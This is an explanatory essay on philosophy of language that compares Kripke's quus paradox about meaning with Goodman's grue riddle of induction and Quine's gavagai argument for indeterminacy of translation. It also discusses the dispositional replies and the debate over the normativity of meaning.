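# Kripke's rule-following paradox compared with Goodman's grue and Quine's indeterminacy of translation

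## The three arguments: quus, grue and gavagai

Kripke's rule-following paradox is a problem in the philosophy of language about what, if anything, makes it true that a person means one thing by a word rather than another. Saul Kripke, an American logician and philosopher, presented it in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), a short book on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. He started from a remark in Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that a rule cannot determine what to do, because any action can be made to fit the rule under some interpretation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* reports that he offered the the argument as Wittgenstein's "as it struck Kripke", not as strict commentary, and thought Wittgenstein would probably disapprove of many of his formulations.

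Kripke compared the paradox with two older arguments. Nelson Goodman's new riddle of induction, published in 1954, is the problem of saying which past regularities give grounds for prediction. W. V. Quine's indeterminacy of translation, published in full in 1960, is the thesis that incompatible translations of a language can fit everything its speakers are disposed to say, and that no fact makes one of them the right one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), Goodman attended Quine's seminars as a graduate student, and the two published a joint paper in 1947.

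### Plus and quus

Suppose a speaker learned to add as a child and has done a great many sums since, but never with a number as large as 57. (Everyone has some such ceiling, since people are finite and the numbers are not; 57 just keeps the example small.) Somebody now asks her for 68 + 57. She works it out and answers 125. A "bizarre" sceptic, as Kripke calls him, tells her that she should have answered 5. In the past, he suggests, she used "plus" and "+" for another function, which Kripke names quus:

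x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57  
x quus y = 5, otherwise

"Otherwise" covers every pair with at least one number of 57 or more. So 20 quus 30 is 50, the same as 20 plus 30, but 3 quus 60 and 68 quus 57 are both 5. Every answer she has ever given is correct for both plus and quus. If she meant quus, and wants to go on using the word as she always has, then "5" is the right reply.

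She will want to say that she meant ordinary addition all along, but she never told herself in advance that 68 + 57 makes 125. She relied on doing the same thing again, and the sceptic asks what "the same thing" was. Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, quotes the key sentence: "In the past I gave myself only a finite number of examples".

Kripke makes two demands on any answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) quotes in full. The answer must say what fact about the speaker constitutes her meaning plus and not quus. That fact must also show how she is justified in replying "125". The second demand is there because some fact might go along with her past answers and still give her no reason for the next one, in which case "125" would be as arbitrary as "5". Kripke wants the directions for the new case to be somehow contained in what she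 meant already. (How much of an "ought" this brings with it is the matter of a long debate over the normativity of meaning, the claim that what one means by a word settles how one ought to use it.)

The sceptic accepts that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, but challenges whether it is the right answer given what the speaker means by "+". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes these as two senses in which "125" can be correct. The sceptic grants the speaker perfect recall and faultless calculation, and lets her cite any fact about her behaviour or her mind. *The meaning paradox* (2020), a course handout on Kripke's text, illustrates the challenge with God, who could examine her whole mental life and still find no fact that determines what she means by "+".

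The sceptic grants the speaker ideal memory and access to her own mind so that he can argue that she fails to produce the fact because there is none. If these powers were limited, her failure would show little, since the fact might still exist. Most commentators therefore read the argument as one about whether facts of meaning exist, and *The paradox and the solution* (2020) cites Kripke's own text for that reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Hannah Ginsborg among those who disagree.

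An obvious reply is that people learn addition as a procedure, not from a list of examples. They count out a heap of marbles for each number, push the two heaps together and count the total. On this reply, a speaker who learned that procedure surely meant plus, because combining heaps of 68 and 57 marbles and counting them gives 125.

The sceptic turns to the word "count". Perhaps the speaker used to mean *quount* by "count", where to quount a heap is to count it in the ordinary way unless someone formed it by joining two heaps, one of which held 57 or more marbles; in that case the answer is 5. Her past counting fits this meaning too. If she objects that she meant the result to be independent of how the heap was formed, the sceptic can give a deviant reading of "independent", another word she has used only finitely many times. More sophisticated definitions of addition face the same problem,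 since each is stated in words or symbols that she has used only finitely many times. Jody Azzouni makes counting the central case instead of adding, on the grounds that children first learn numbers by applying them to sets of things. This change does not help against the sceptic, but it shows that the problem has nothing to do with written numerals.

The sceptic at first questions only what the speaker meant by "plus" in the past, because the two of them need a shared language for their conversation. If he doubted from the outset what "plus" means now, he could not state his hypothesis. But the doubt spreads to present meaning too. If no fact about the speaker made it the case that she meant plus yesterday, then no fact of that kind makes it the case today, because her present state contains nothing that her earlier states lacked. The whole idea of meaning then "vanishes into thin air",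 in Kripke's phrase.

To reach the skeptical conclusion, Kripke has to reject each candidate for the fact that the speaker meant plus rather than quus, including the speaker's dispositions to answer, the simplicity of the plus hypothesis, a characteristic inner experience, a mental image, and a state of meaning plus that can't be analyzed further. He finds the conclusion intolerable, and his book goes on to offer an answer based on agreement within a community. The setup of the paradox, however, requires only a deviant function that fits the speaker's past use.

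### Green and grue

Goodman's riddle is about induction, reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. People have examined many emeralds and found every one green, so they conclude that all emeralds are green, including the ones still in the ground. A natural account of why this is good reasoning is that instances confirm a generalization, so each green emerald lends some support to "all emeralds are green". *Goodman's new riddle of induction* explains that Goodman's example is aimed at this account.

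Choose a date in the future and call it t. A thing is *grue* if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. A thing is *bleen* if someone examines it before t and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. The two new words relate to the two old ones like this:

| | A green thing is | A blue thing is |
|---|---|---|
| Examined before t | grue | bleen |
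| Not examined before t | bleen | grue |

All the emeralds that anyone has examined so far are green. It is not yet t, so they are all also grue. If instances confirm generalizations, these emeralds support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. Now consider an emerald that a miner will first dig up after t. The first generalization implies that it is green, and the second that it is blue. It cannot be both, but no observation so far fits one generalization and conflicts with the other.

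Hardly anyone hesitates over which prediction to make, but the riddle is to explain what makes it better. In Goodman's terms, "green" is *projectible*, meaning that its observed instances support predictions about unobserved cases, and "grue" is not. In a July 1947 letter to Quine and the philosopher Morton White, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Goodman wrote that he could usually tell whether a predicate was projectible but could not adequately define the notion.

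Much of the vocabulary of science is invented, so "grue" cannot be dismissed as a trick word just because it is invented too. A better objection is that its definition mentions a date, whereas "green" describes only a colour. Goodman replies that this depends on which words one starts with. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could learn "green" by reading the table in the other direction: a thing is green if someone examines it before t and it is grue, or if nobody examines it before t and it is bleen. To her, "green" is the word whose definition mentions a date. Each pair of words defines the other by a formula of the same shape, so the form of the definitions cannot show which pair is the good one.

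John D. Norton argues that the symmetry holds only in a contrived world that contains emeralds and hardly any other physical facts, or if one rewrites the whole of science in grue-like terms. In either case, "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" describe the same physical facts or differ in some way that nobody can express, so no account of induction should be expected to choose between them. In realistic settings, he holds, the symmetry fails. The two definitions still mirror each other, but his argument puts in doubt how much follows from that once emeralds are considered together with light, pigments and everything else that physics covers. Goodman himself explained the difference by the history of the words. "Green" has far greater *entrenchment* than "grue" because it has figured much more often in past predictions.

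Two non-equivalent definitions of "grue" are in use. The one above depends on when a thing is examined. Under the other, a thing is grue if it is green before t and blue from t onwards, regardless of when it is examined. Chart (1997), in *The New Riddle of Induction*, identifies the first definition as the original and warns that some proposed solutions work only against the second. This may be because the second requires a stone that stays grue to turn from green to blue at t, and a critic can object to that change. Under the original definition, no emerald has to change colour, since the grue hypothesis implies that the unexamined stones were blue from the start.

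Kripke uses the second version. *On Kripke's and Goodman's Uses of 'Grue'* (1993) cites his wording, in which grass has been grue in the past and the question is whether it will be grue in the future. By the original definition, a lawn that somebody has already examined and found green is permanently grue, so the prediction that it will still be grue tomorrow involves nothing unusual. In the second version only the time matters, so the lawn has to turn blue to remain grue.

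### Rabbit and gavagai

Quine (1960), in *Word and Object*, imagines a linguist translating a language that no outsider has ever learned, with no interpreter and no related language to help. He calls this *radical translation*. The linguist's only evidence is what happens around the speakers and what they say and do in response. She aims to produce a *translation manual*, a complete scheme that pairs the sentences of their language with sentences of hers.

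A linguist hears a local man say "Gavagai" as a rabbit runs past, and she writes down "Rabbit" as a tentative translation. To test it, she has to ask him "Gavagai?" herself, because what he volunteers isn't enough. If the language has separate sentences for "Animal" and "Rabbit", a man who says the second when a rabbit appears hasn't shown whether he would also agree to the first. She must therefore be able to recognise yes and no. Suppose she often hears "Evet" and "Yok" in reply to her questions. She repeats the man's own statements back to him, and if he mostly answers "Evet", she takes it to mean yes.

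The linguist can now ask her informant "Gavagai?" in different situations. He says no in an empty clearing and yes when a rabbit appears, so the sight of the rabbit has prompted his assent. Quine defines a sentence's *stimulus meaning* as the set of all stimulations that would prompt a speaker to assent to it, together with the set that would prompt him to dissent. He speaks of stimulations rather than rabbits because a good enough fake would prompt the same answer. Stimulus meaning depends on the speaker's dispositions, his tendencies to respond in certain ways under certain conditions, so it also covers situations in which she never asks the question. If "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" have the same stimulus meaning, she has translated the sentence correctly. She might be wrong that they do, but only in the way that anyone who generalizes from samples might be wrong.

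The linguist supposes that the *word* "gavagai" applies to rabbits, but it might instead apply to rabbit stages, which are brief temporal slices of a rabbit, or to undetached rabbit parts. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also a rabbit stage and rabbit parts, so the speaker would answer yes and no in the same situations whichever of these the word applied to. Pointing does not help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a stage and a part.

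The linguist could point twice at one animal, a minute apart, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. A yes would not settle whether gavagais are rabbits or rabbit stages, because its meaning depends on how she translates the question. If the local expression she uses means "is the same as", a yes rules out stages, since she pointed at two different ones. A rival linguist can translate that expression as "is a stage of the same animal as" and conclude from the same yes that gavagais are rabbit stages. Each can protect their choice by adjusting the translation of plurals, pronouns and the other small words used to count and identify things. Critics, among them Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor, have tried to design questions that would force a decision. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* contrasts them with Christopher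 Hookway and Mark Richard, who hold that further adjustments will always be available.

Quine later found a case in a real language, Japanese. The phrase for "five oxen" has a small word, called a classifier, between the numeral and the noun. If the classifier is read as part of the numeral, the noun means "ox", but if it is attached to the noun, the noun means "cattle", as in "five head of cattle". The whole phrase means the same either way. *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) quotes his conclusion that "there is no question of right and wrong" between the two accounts.

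So far the two linguists differ over what words refer to, but their translations of a whole sentence such as "Gavagai" are true on the same occasions. Quine calls this the inscrutability of reference. The indeterminacy of translation itself is a stronger claim, about whole sentences. Only a small part of any language is tied closely to what speakers can see and hear. To translate the rest, a linguist has to divide utterances into recurring pieces, pair the pieces with English words and constructions, and build translations from these pairs. Quine holds that two manuals made this way could both fit every speech disposition of every speaker and still translate some sentences in ways that are not even rough paraphrases of each other. One translation might be true and the other false, provided that no stimulation would lead speakers to assent to either.

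Indeterminacy in the translation of whole sentences is harder to illustrate. Quine admits that he cannot produce two complete rival translation manuals, since writing the second would mean doing all the work of the first again. He argues from the nature of the evidence and, in later work, from scientific theory. Suppose that theories A and B imply all the same observations but differ in what they say about unobservable things. Two linguists who both believe A could match all of a foreign community's observation sentences with their own, and then one could credit the community with A and the other with B. Nothing in the community's dispositions to speak would count against either translation. Robert Kirk has objected that this argument depends on assuming what the rabbit case was meant to establish. The claim about sentences does seem to have less support than the claim about words, for which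 there are at least worked examples.

Noam Chomsky objected that the linguists are merely short of evidence, like scientists everywhere. Theories in physics also go beyond the data, and nobody infers that there is no truth about electrons. Quine agreed that evidence *underdetermines* theory in physics, meaning that more than one theory fits all possible observations. But a physicist who has adopted a theory can then take the facts to be as the theory describes them, whereas adopting a theory of nature does not settle which translation is right. On Quine's view, both manuals still fit even given the whole truth about nature, as the best theory describes it, down to the state of every nerve. The linguist who prefers one of them has missed nothing, because there is not, in Quine's words, "an objective matter to be right or wrong about".

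In all three arguments, finite evidence fits rival hypotheses. The sums someone has done fit both plus and quus, the emeralds observed so far fit both green and grue, and the answers in a linguist's notebook fit both rabbits and rabbit stages. Quine goes further and maintains that the rival translations also fit everything the speakers would say if asked.

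## Goodman's riddle: what to predict and what was meant

Kripke compares his paradox with Goodman's riddle in only a few remarks, several of which Kowalenko quotes in *The Putnam-Goodman-Kripke Paradox*. In one of these, Kripke calls Goodman's basic strategy "strikingly close" to Wittgenstein's sceptical arguments. Kripke also uses "grue" to build a colour version of the quus problem.

In this version, the speaker learned "green" from a sample and has kept an image of its colour in mind as a guide. After time t, she looks at a blue object and does not call it green. The sceptic says she should, because she may have meant grue by "green" all along. In Kripke's version of the word, an object is grue before t if it is green then, and grue from t onwards if it is blue then. Her image dates from before t, when its colour was both green and grue, so it may have been meant to direct her to grue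 things. If so, "green" as she meant it applies to the blue object, which is now grue.

She might answer that she decided in advance to apply "green" to whatever had the same colour as the sample. But she has used "same colour" only finitely often too, and the sceptic rereads it as "same schmolor". Kripke doesn't finish defining "schmolor", but the definition is easy to complete on the model of grue, so that a thing that is green before t and a thing that is blue afterwards share a schmolor. She might then insist that things of the same colour look alike, whereas this object looks nothing like her sample. Kowalenko borrows a reply from the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker, who in 1975 used "ingrustinguishable" as a deviant counterpart of "indistinguishable". The sceptic did the same in arithmetic when he reread "count" as "quount".

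Later in the book Kripke puts the contrast with Goodman as a pair of questions, which the abstract of *On Kripke's and Goodman's Uses of 'Grue'* reproduces. Goodman's question is why we should not expect grass to stay grue, given that it always has been so far. The question Kripke finds in Wittgenstein is who is to say that the speaker did not mean grue by "green", so that she should now call the sky "green" and not the grass. (The sky comes in because, from t onwards, it is blue things that are grue.)

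Wittgenstein himself had raised a similar question about colour words. The notes to the same article cite a passage from 1937–38 in which he asked how he knew that a colour was "red", and one from 1943–44 in which he asked how he knew that "green" was the name of the colour he was seeing. The later passage came out only after Kripke had first lectured on the paradox, in 1976.

Others besides Kripke have seen the likeness to Goodman. Kowalenko lists earlier remarks on it by Simon Blackburn in 1969 and Ian Hacking in 1975. Hilary Putnam pointed it out in his foreword to the 1983 edition of Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, and credited the philosopher Catherine Elgin with suggesting it.

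Kripke's definition of "grue" differs from Goodman's original one, and at least one critic thinks Kripke seriously misunderstands the riddle by defining it this way. But Kowalenko points out that Goodman used the same definition in a 1960 paper. Goodman also noted from the start that predicates that don't mention a date cause the same trouble, and Kowalenko's example is "green, or under the Eiffel Tower and blue". This makes grue more like quus, whose definition mentions the size of numbers but not times.

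### The same grass, two questions

Suppose that t has passed and the speaker is standing in front of a green lawn, whose colour she can see clearly.

Goodman asks what colour a person should expect grass to be before she looks at it. All the grass she has seen is both green and grue, and the riddle is to say why it is better evidence that the next grass will be green than that it will be grue. Goodman assumes that everyone knows what the two words apply to. He uses "green" in its ordinary sense and defines "grue" before asking about it, so the doubt is only about grass that nobody has looked at yet.

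Kripke's question is whether a speaker looking at a lawn should call it "green", given what she has meant by the word. The question arises even though nobody doubts the lawn's colour or the record of what she has called "green" up to now. The sceptic's challenge over 68 + 57 has the same form.

What she expects and what she means can vary independently. Here is what she would say before t about the grass after t, on each combination:

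| | By "green" she means green | By "green" she means grue |
|---|---|---|
| She expects green grass | "It will be green" | "It will not be green" |
| She expects blue grass | "It will not be green" | "It will be green" |

If two people mean different things by "green", they may both say "It will be green" and expect different colours, or expect the same colour and contradict each other in words. Goodman asks which expectation a speaker's evidence supports, while Kripke's question is about what the speaker meant by "green".

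The table also suggests a reply to the sceptic, though he can challenge it too. If she expected green grass and said "It will be green", she must have meant green, so perhaps her expectation is the fact he is asking for. But he can ask what made it an expectation of green grass. If she put it to herself in words, he can reinterpret the words, and if she formed a mental picture, he can raise the same objection to it that he raised to the colour sample. Goodman doesn't face this problem because he never questions what people's expectations are about.

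Karaağaç (2004), in *A Critical Evaluation of Kripke's Interpretation of Wittgenstein*, sets out the quus and grue arguments in numbered steps, but has to add a step to Goodman's to make the two match. The added step is that a blue emerald, first examined after t, accords with the hypothesis "All emeralds are green". The corresponding step in the quus argument is the whole of Kripke's sceptical challenge, but Goodman's riddle has no such step. In his riddle, the green and grue hypotheses must conflict over that emerald, because otherwise there would be nothing to choose between.

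The two problems still share a form. Yablo (2011), in *The Kripkenstein Paradox*, a set of lecture notes whose title uses a common nickname for Kripke's Wittgenstein, lists three "paradoxes of extrapolation". The oldest, David Hume's from the eighteenth century, is why the pattern of green emeralds should continue at all. Goodman asks why we should expect later emeralds to resemble earlier ones in being green, when they could equally resemble them in being grue. Kripke asks why the speaker's word "green" should not be true of unexamined emeralds that are grue, and so blue. In each case, something finite has to extend to cases nobody has dealt with yet. For Hume and Goodman it is a body of observations, and for Kripke it is what the speaker grasped when she learned the word.

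### If she knew the colour of everything

Suppose now that the speaker knows the colour of every object at every time, past and future. She has nothing left to predict, since she already knows that the lawn will be green after t. We can still ask Goodman's theoretical question about people without her knowledge, which is whether they had good grounds for expecting green grass. Their being right doesn't settle this, because a bad inference can have a true conclusion. But whatever the answer, she has no doubt about the colour of the grass.

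Her knowledge does not answer the sceptic. She could write out complete lists of green things and grue things, with the times at which they are so. The lists would be identical up to t and have no entry in common from t onwards. The sceptic asks which list she meant by "green", and neither contains that information, because both are about the colours of objects and the question is about her. Adding everything she ever said or felt, which the sceptic allows her to cite, would not help either.

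In arithmetic, a speaker who never miscalculates can work out any entry in the table for plus or the table for quus. This is perhaps the clearest sign that the quus problem is not about prediction.

However, her knowledge has to take some form. If she keeps it in sentences, one list has the heading "green", and the sceptic can ask what that heading means. Kowalenko relies here on Putnam's permutation argument, a proof that one can reshuffle the reference of words throughout a language without changing any sentence's truth value. Kowalenko argues that it implies that even a theory containing every true sentence, including those about emeralds after t, would have unintended interpretations.

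This supports the claim that complete knowledge of colours leaves meaning open. But it casts doubt on the claim that such knowledge settles the prediction, because she can learn what to expect from a sentence such as "The lawn will be green" only if "green" has a definite meaning. The test separates the two problems only if we assume, as Goodman does, that the words have definite meanings.

Kripke may have had this in mind when he wrote that serious consideration of Goodman's problem "may prove impossible without consideration of Wittgenstein's", a remark Kowalenko also quotes. Goodman's riddle presupposes that "green" and "grue" have different extensions and that we know which is which, but the sceptic denies that any fact about us gives our words one extension rather than another. The sceptic's problem does not obviously depend on Goodman's, since the sceptic needs no view about which predictions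 are good. Kowalenko goes further and treats Goodman's riddle as an instance of a wider problem, as does Dorst (2014) in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*. Dependence alone does not justify this, since a weather forecast also presupposes that "rain" means something, and that does not make predicting the weather a problem in the philosophy of language.

### Objections to Kripke's use of "grue"

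Hacking returned to the comparison in 1993, in *On Kripke's and Goodman's Uses of 'Grue'*, and found Kripke's question about the sky and the grass odd. In a passage that Karaağaç quotes, he objects that what he meant in the past "seldom matters to how I ought to use a word". Even if he had meant grue by "green", he says, it would not follow that he should now call the sky "green" instead of the grass.

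He is surely right about ordinary cases. Someone who grew up thinking a fortnight was ten days should use the word for fourteen days once she learns its correct meaning, whatever she used to mean by it. If a speaker had meant grue by "green", it would likewise be sensible for her to start using the word as everyone else does.

But Kripke's "should" is conditional. In his discussion of dispositions, which Karaağaç also quotes, he writes that *if* he intends to accord with his past meaning of "+", he should answer "125". Someone without that intention is free to change. The advice to talk like everyone else also assumes that everyone else means something by "green". The sceptic can doubt this too, since even together they have used the word only finitely many times. He also starts with past meaning but goes on to question present meaning. So Hacking's objection counts against Kripke's wording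 of the grass example, but much less against the argument it illustrates.

Barry Allen had already taken the sceptic's side in "Gruesome Arithmetic: Kripke's Sceptic Replies" (1989), and Kowalenko lists him among the defenders of the paradox. Allen commented on a draft of Hacking's article, and Hacking thanks him in a note but regrets that "I am still at some distance from his position".

Karaağaç also reports that Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker, two prominent critics of Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein, described Kripke's core problem as "a normative version" of Goodman's riddle. The description is helpful up to a point, but it could suggest that Goodman's riddle is not normative, when it concerns which predictions people are right to make. The two problems differ in the standard for being right, which is the evidence about emeralds in Goodman's case and what the speaker meant in Kripke's.

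The two problems also require different kinds of solution. Dorst distinguishes two tasks that people conflate when they discuss the riddle. One is to separate acceptable inductions from the rest, and the other is to justify the acceptable ones. Goodman was mainly interested in the first task, and he thought the second involved little more. He held that a prediction is justified if it conforms to valid rules of induction, and that the rules are valid if they accurately codify the inductions people accept. A comparable answer would not satisfy Kripke, because a rule that picked out "125", "green" and all the other answers people accept would still not supply a fact about the speaker that made those the answers she should give.

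Attaching a label solves neither problem. Dorst observes that saying good inductions are the ones with projectible predicates doesn't help if the only way to recognize a projectible predicate is to check whether it occurs in good inductions. Yablo makes the same complaint about the idea that the speaker grasped the meaning of "plus" in a flash, calling it "just a label, not a solution".

### Is the riddle a form of rule-following scepticism?

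Sahu argues in *Is New Riddle of Induction a Form of Rule-Following Skepticism?* that Goodman's riddle is rule-following scepticism in a different setting, and that Goodman anticipated Kripke. Sahu starts from the idea that a rule must both pick out the correct action from those available and supply a reason for it. A chess computer may make the right move, but the rightness of the move does not explain why the computer made it.

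Sahu then treats induction as a case of following rules. Past observations correspond to past sums, and projecting "green" to a new emerald is like applying "plus" to a new pair of numbers. Any rule must make a selection and justify it, so a rule of induction must select one of the hypotheses that fit the evidence and justify choosing it. Sahu says that because the observations fit both hypotheses, someone who has followed the "green-rule" so far cannot now tell it from the "grue-rule".

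That last step goes beyond Goodman. The person in his riddle can tell the two rules apart. She knows both definitions and the exact date on which they will start to give different results, but she cannot say why she should trust one over the other. Confusion about which rule she has been following comes from Kripke's problem, and Sahu has added it to Goodman's.

Sahu concedes that Goodman might reject this reading, and that one problem concerns induction while the other concerns meaning, but regards such differences as superficial. In the lawn example, they seem more than superficial. Once t has passed, she can find out which prediction was right by looking at the grass, but she can't find out that way whether she used to mean green or grue.

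## Quine's indeterminacy: which facts count and what one ought to say

Quine's thesis, like the quus argument and unlike Goodman's riddle, is about meaning from the start. Kripke identifies two differences between Quine's argument and the sceptic's. Quine argues from behaviour, whereas the sceptic lets the speaker look anywhere, including in her own mind, for a fact that determines what she meant. Quine also treats questions about meaning as questions about how people are disposed to speak, while the sceptic asks what the speaker ought to say, given what she meant.

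### Behaviour and inner experience

Quine thought that psychologists could choose whether to be behaviourists, but that "in linguistics one has no choice". His reason, in a passage Byrne quotes in *Soames on Quine and Davidson*, is how people learn to speak. A child watches what others say and do and tries out words, and people who can see the same situation encourage or correct her. As long as her use of a word passes these outward checks, what goes on in her mind between them makes no difference to whether she has mastered the language. Quine concludes that linguistic meaning contains nothing beyond what overt behaviour can show.

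Byrne objects that this confuses the evidence for a fact with the fact itself. People discovered atoms through observation, but the existence of atoms doesn't depend on what anyone observes. A child might likewise learn from behaviour that "rabbit" refers to rabbits, even if behaviour doesn't make it so.

Kripke's book says that the sceptic imposes "no behaviorist limitations" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy), so facts about inner experience are allowed as evidence. Kripke imagines a speaker who gets a particular kind of headache whenever she thinks of the plus sign. She may remember the headache perfectly, but it gives her no reason to answer "125" rather than "5". Pinto (2001), in *Dispositionalism and Meaning Skepticism*, doubts that understanding a word has any distinctive feel by which she could tell meaning plus from meaning quus.

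Kripke's sceptic finds no fact that settles meaning in either behaviour or the mind, which is a stronger result than Quine's, since Quine considers only behaviour. Someone who accepts Quine's argument but not his behaviourism can conclude that he missed a mental fact. Kripke points out that such a person could even turn the argument against behaviourism, since a theory of meaning that cannot distinguish rabbits from rabbit stages is presumably a bad theory. Appealing to mental facts does not work in the quus case, because the sceptic has already considered them. *The meaning paradox* notes that Quine assumes inner evidence is irrelevant, whereas Kripke reaches that as a conclusion. Jones calls Kripke's scepticism more radical for the same reason. Kripke also suggests that if inner evidence cannot separate plus from quus, perhaps it cannot separate rabbits from rabbit stages either, in which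 case Quine's problem arises even for people who reject behaviourism.

The stronger claim is also harder to establish, because Quine has one kind of evidence to consider, while the sceptic has to rule out every candidate for the missing fact. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts at least ten candidates in Kripke's second chapter. A single fact that Kripke overlooked or dismissed too quickly would be enough to answer the sceptic.

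But Quine's argument may not need all of his behaviourism. Byrne suggests restating it with facts about how people use expressions instead of facts about behaviour. He cites Vann McGee, who argues that a plausible case for indeterminacy remains even if "use" includes what someone does with a word in silent thought. That version of the argument would be much closer to Kripke's.

### Two kinds of rival interpretation

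The hypothesis that the speaker means quus fits all the sums she has done, but not all those she is disposed to do. Even before anyone asked her for 68 + 57, she was disposed to answer "125". A linguist who translates her "+" as "quus" therefore has to say that she gets an easy sum wrong. A linguist who translates "gavagai" as "rabbit stage" never has to attribute such a mistake to the informant, whose answers are just as true on that translation as on the usual one.

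This is partly because the sceptic reinterprets only one word. He leaves "68", "57" and "equals" with their ordinary meanings, so a single new sum can count against him. Quine's linguist, by contrast, can protect the translation "rabbit stage" by adjusting the rest of her manual.

The sceptic can reply that a person who means quus may still be disposed to make mistakes. But Kripke also redefines his deviant function so that the sceptic doesn't need to assume any mistakes. The new function agrees with addition for all numbers small enough for the speaker to have any disposition to add them, and gives 5 for the rest. Boghossian (2015), in *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?*, calls such functions "quus-like" and the numbers beyond the limit "inaccessible". Some numerals are so long that the speaker would die before she finished reading them. She can shorten many of them by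 writing powers, such as 10 to the power of 100, but there is still a largest number she can handle this way. She also has to learn what powers are from words she already understands, and the sceptic can question what she means by those words.

A quus-like function fits every answer the speaker has given or is disposed to give, as Quine's rival translation manuals do, but for a different reason. The quus-like function fits because the speaker's dispositions are finite. If she lived for ever and could add numbers of any size, each such function would eventually conflict with one of her answers. A translation in terms of rabbit stages would still fit, because Quine's rival manuals give different translations of the same answers.

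Bostrom (1995), in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, draws another distinction, between *macroindeterminacy* and *microindeterminacy*. Quine is concerned with macroindeterminacy, in which correct manuals give radically different translations of a sentence. Even if he is wrong, and every correct manual agrees with the standard one on the whole, there might still be microindeterminacy, or looseness in the details. Bostrom's examples include whether two utterances of "That is a reindeer" cover exactly the same borderline animals, and whether a speaker who says "I am adding" means adding or some quus-like operation. Refuting Quine would therefore not answer the sceptic.

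Kripke's original quus function agrees with addition for only 3,249 pairs of numbers, counting from zero, and differs from it for infinitely many, so it is a little odd to call the difference between plus and quus a detail. But the word "detail" suits the quus-like functions in practice, since a community that meant one of them would do its accounts exactly as everyone else does.

### The dispositional answer

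The speaker's disposition to say "125" is also an obvious candidate for the fact the sceptic wants. On the simplest dispositional theory, she means plus by "+" if she is disposed to reply with the sum whenever someone asks her for "m + n". Kripke objects that her dispositions are finite, that some are dispositions to make mistakes, and that none of them determines what she *ought* to say.

The simplest theory requires the speaker to have a disposition for every pair of numbers, but she has none for inaccessible numbers. Simon Blackburn replied that an ordinary glass has infinitely many dispositions, since it would break if struck at any point or angle. Boghossian agrees about the glass, but the glass would break in each of those cases, whereas the speaker would not answer each of those sums.

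Perhaps the speaker has the disposition but something stops her from showing it. A fragile glass is still fragile if a sorcerer stands by, ready to make it unbreakable the moment it falls. C. B. Martin and John Heil use cases like this to defend the dispositional theory. Boghossian follows Toby Handfield and Alexander Bird in finding the comparison unconvincing, because the speaker is stopped by her own mind's inability to hold the numbers rather than by something external like the sorcerer.

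A defender of dispositions can also say that a speaker would give the sum if she had a larger brain and a much longer life. Kripke answers that nobody knows what she would do then. She might go mad, or start to follow a quus-like rule. Boghossian notes that this shows only that the claim is unsupported, not that it is false. The defender can avoid Kripke's objection by stipulating that the speaker would carry out her intentions about large numbers, but then the theory explains meaning in terms of intention, and the sceptic will ask what made it an intention to add.

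None of this is a problem for Quine, because he never held that dispositions single out one function as the meaning of "+". He can accept the gaps in them as further indeterminacy.

Mistakes raise a different difficulty. Suppose someone regularly forgets to carry a digit. Her answers match some function other than addition, and the simplest theory implies that she means that function and never makes a mistake. Kripke imagines a person who forgets to carry even when she is well rested and in pleasant surroundings, so counting only the answers people would give in ideal conditions would not exclude all such mistakes. Boghossian adds that the best conditions vary from one creature to another. Quiet suits humans, but Jabba the Hutt, the giant slug in the *Star Wars* films, may do arithmetic best in a noisy room with harsh lighting, and he could mean addition too.

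Quine's stimulus meaning can include a speaker's mistakes, because it only records what would prompt her to say yes or no. But his translator must decide whether the woman who forgets to carry is adding badly or correctly computing some other function. In a passage that Bostrom quotes, Quine describes translators as weighing "incommensurable values", such as how strange they may make a speaker's beliefs in order to keep her grammar and meanings simple. Kripke assumes that the woman means plus and makes mistakes, and he faults the dispositional theory for not giving that result. For Quine, that interpretation may only be the more convenient translation.

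### Correct answers and what one ought to say

Even a complete set of error-free dispositions would only describe what the speaker will say. Kripke holds that the relation of meaning to future use is "normative, not descriptive", so if she meant plus, she *should* answer "125". In a well-known 1989 formulation, Boghossian says that if "green" means green, it applies correctly only to green things.

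Critics of the normativity of meaning, of whom Anandi Hattiangadi is one of the most prominent, accept the remark about correctness but deny that any "ought" follows from it. A pupil who means plus by "+" might write "68 + 57 = 5" to annoy her teacher. Her answer is incorrect, but if she ought to have written "125", that is because pupils should do their exercises properly, or because she will want to pass the course. What she means by "+" determines which answer is correct, but whether she ought to give that answer depends on her other aims and duties.

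Boghossian says his 1989 paper expressed substantial doubt about the normativity of meaning, though people often cite it in support of the idea. In his later work he argues that using a word incorrectly may just be applying it to something outside its extension. He also thinks Kripke's objection would fail even if the *concept* of meaning were normative. A utilitarian can hold that an act's goodness consists in producing the greatest happiness without holding that "good" means the same as "produces the greatest happiness". Similarly, meaning plus could consist in having certain dispositions even if the two concepts differ.

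He replaces it with an argument about explanation. The speaker is disposed to say "125" partly because she means plus. If meaning plus were just that disposition, it would have to explain itself, which nothing can do.

The critics seem to be right about the pupil, but the sceptic does not need the stronger "ought". He can ask whether "125" or "5" is the correct answer, given what the speaker meant, without deciding whether she has a duty to answer correctly. The objections from finitude and from mistakes depend only on this notion of correctness.

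The debate matters more for the comparison with Quine. Kripke uses the colour word "sepia" to illustrate how he differs from Quine. On his reading of Quine, once someone has learned the word from enough samples and responds reliably to the colour, "there is no question" about what she means. *The meaning paradox* calls this unfair to Quine, who would say that her responses settle how she will react and how smoothly she can talk to others, but not whether she means sepia or sepia surface.

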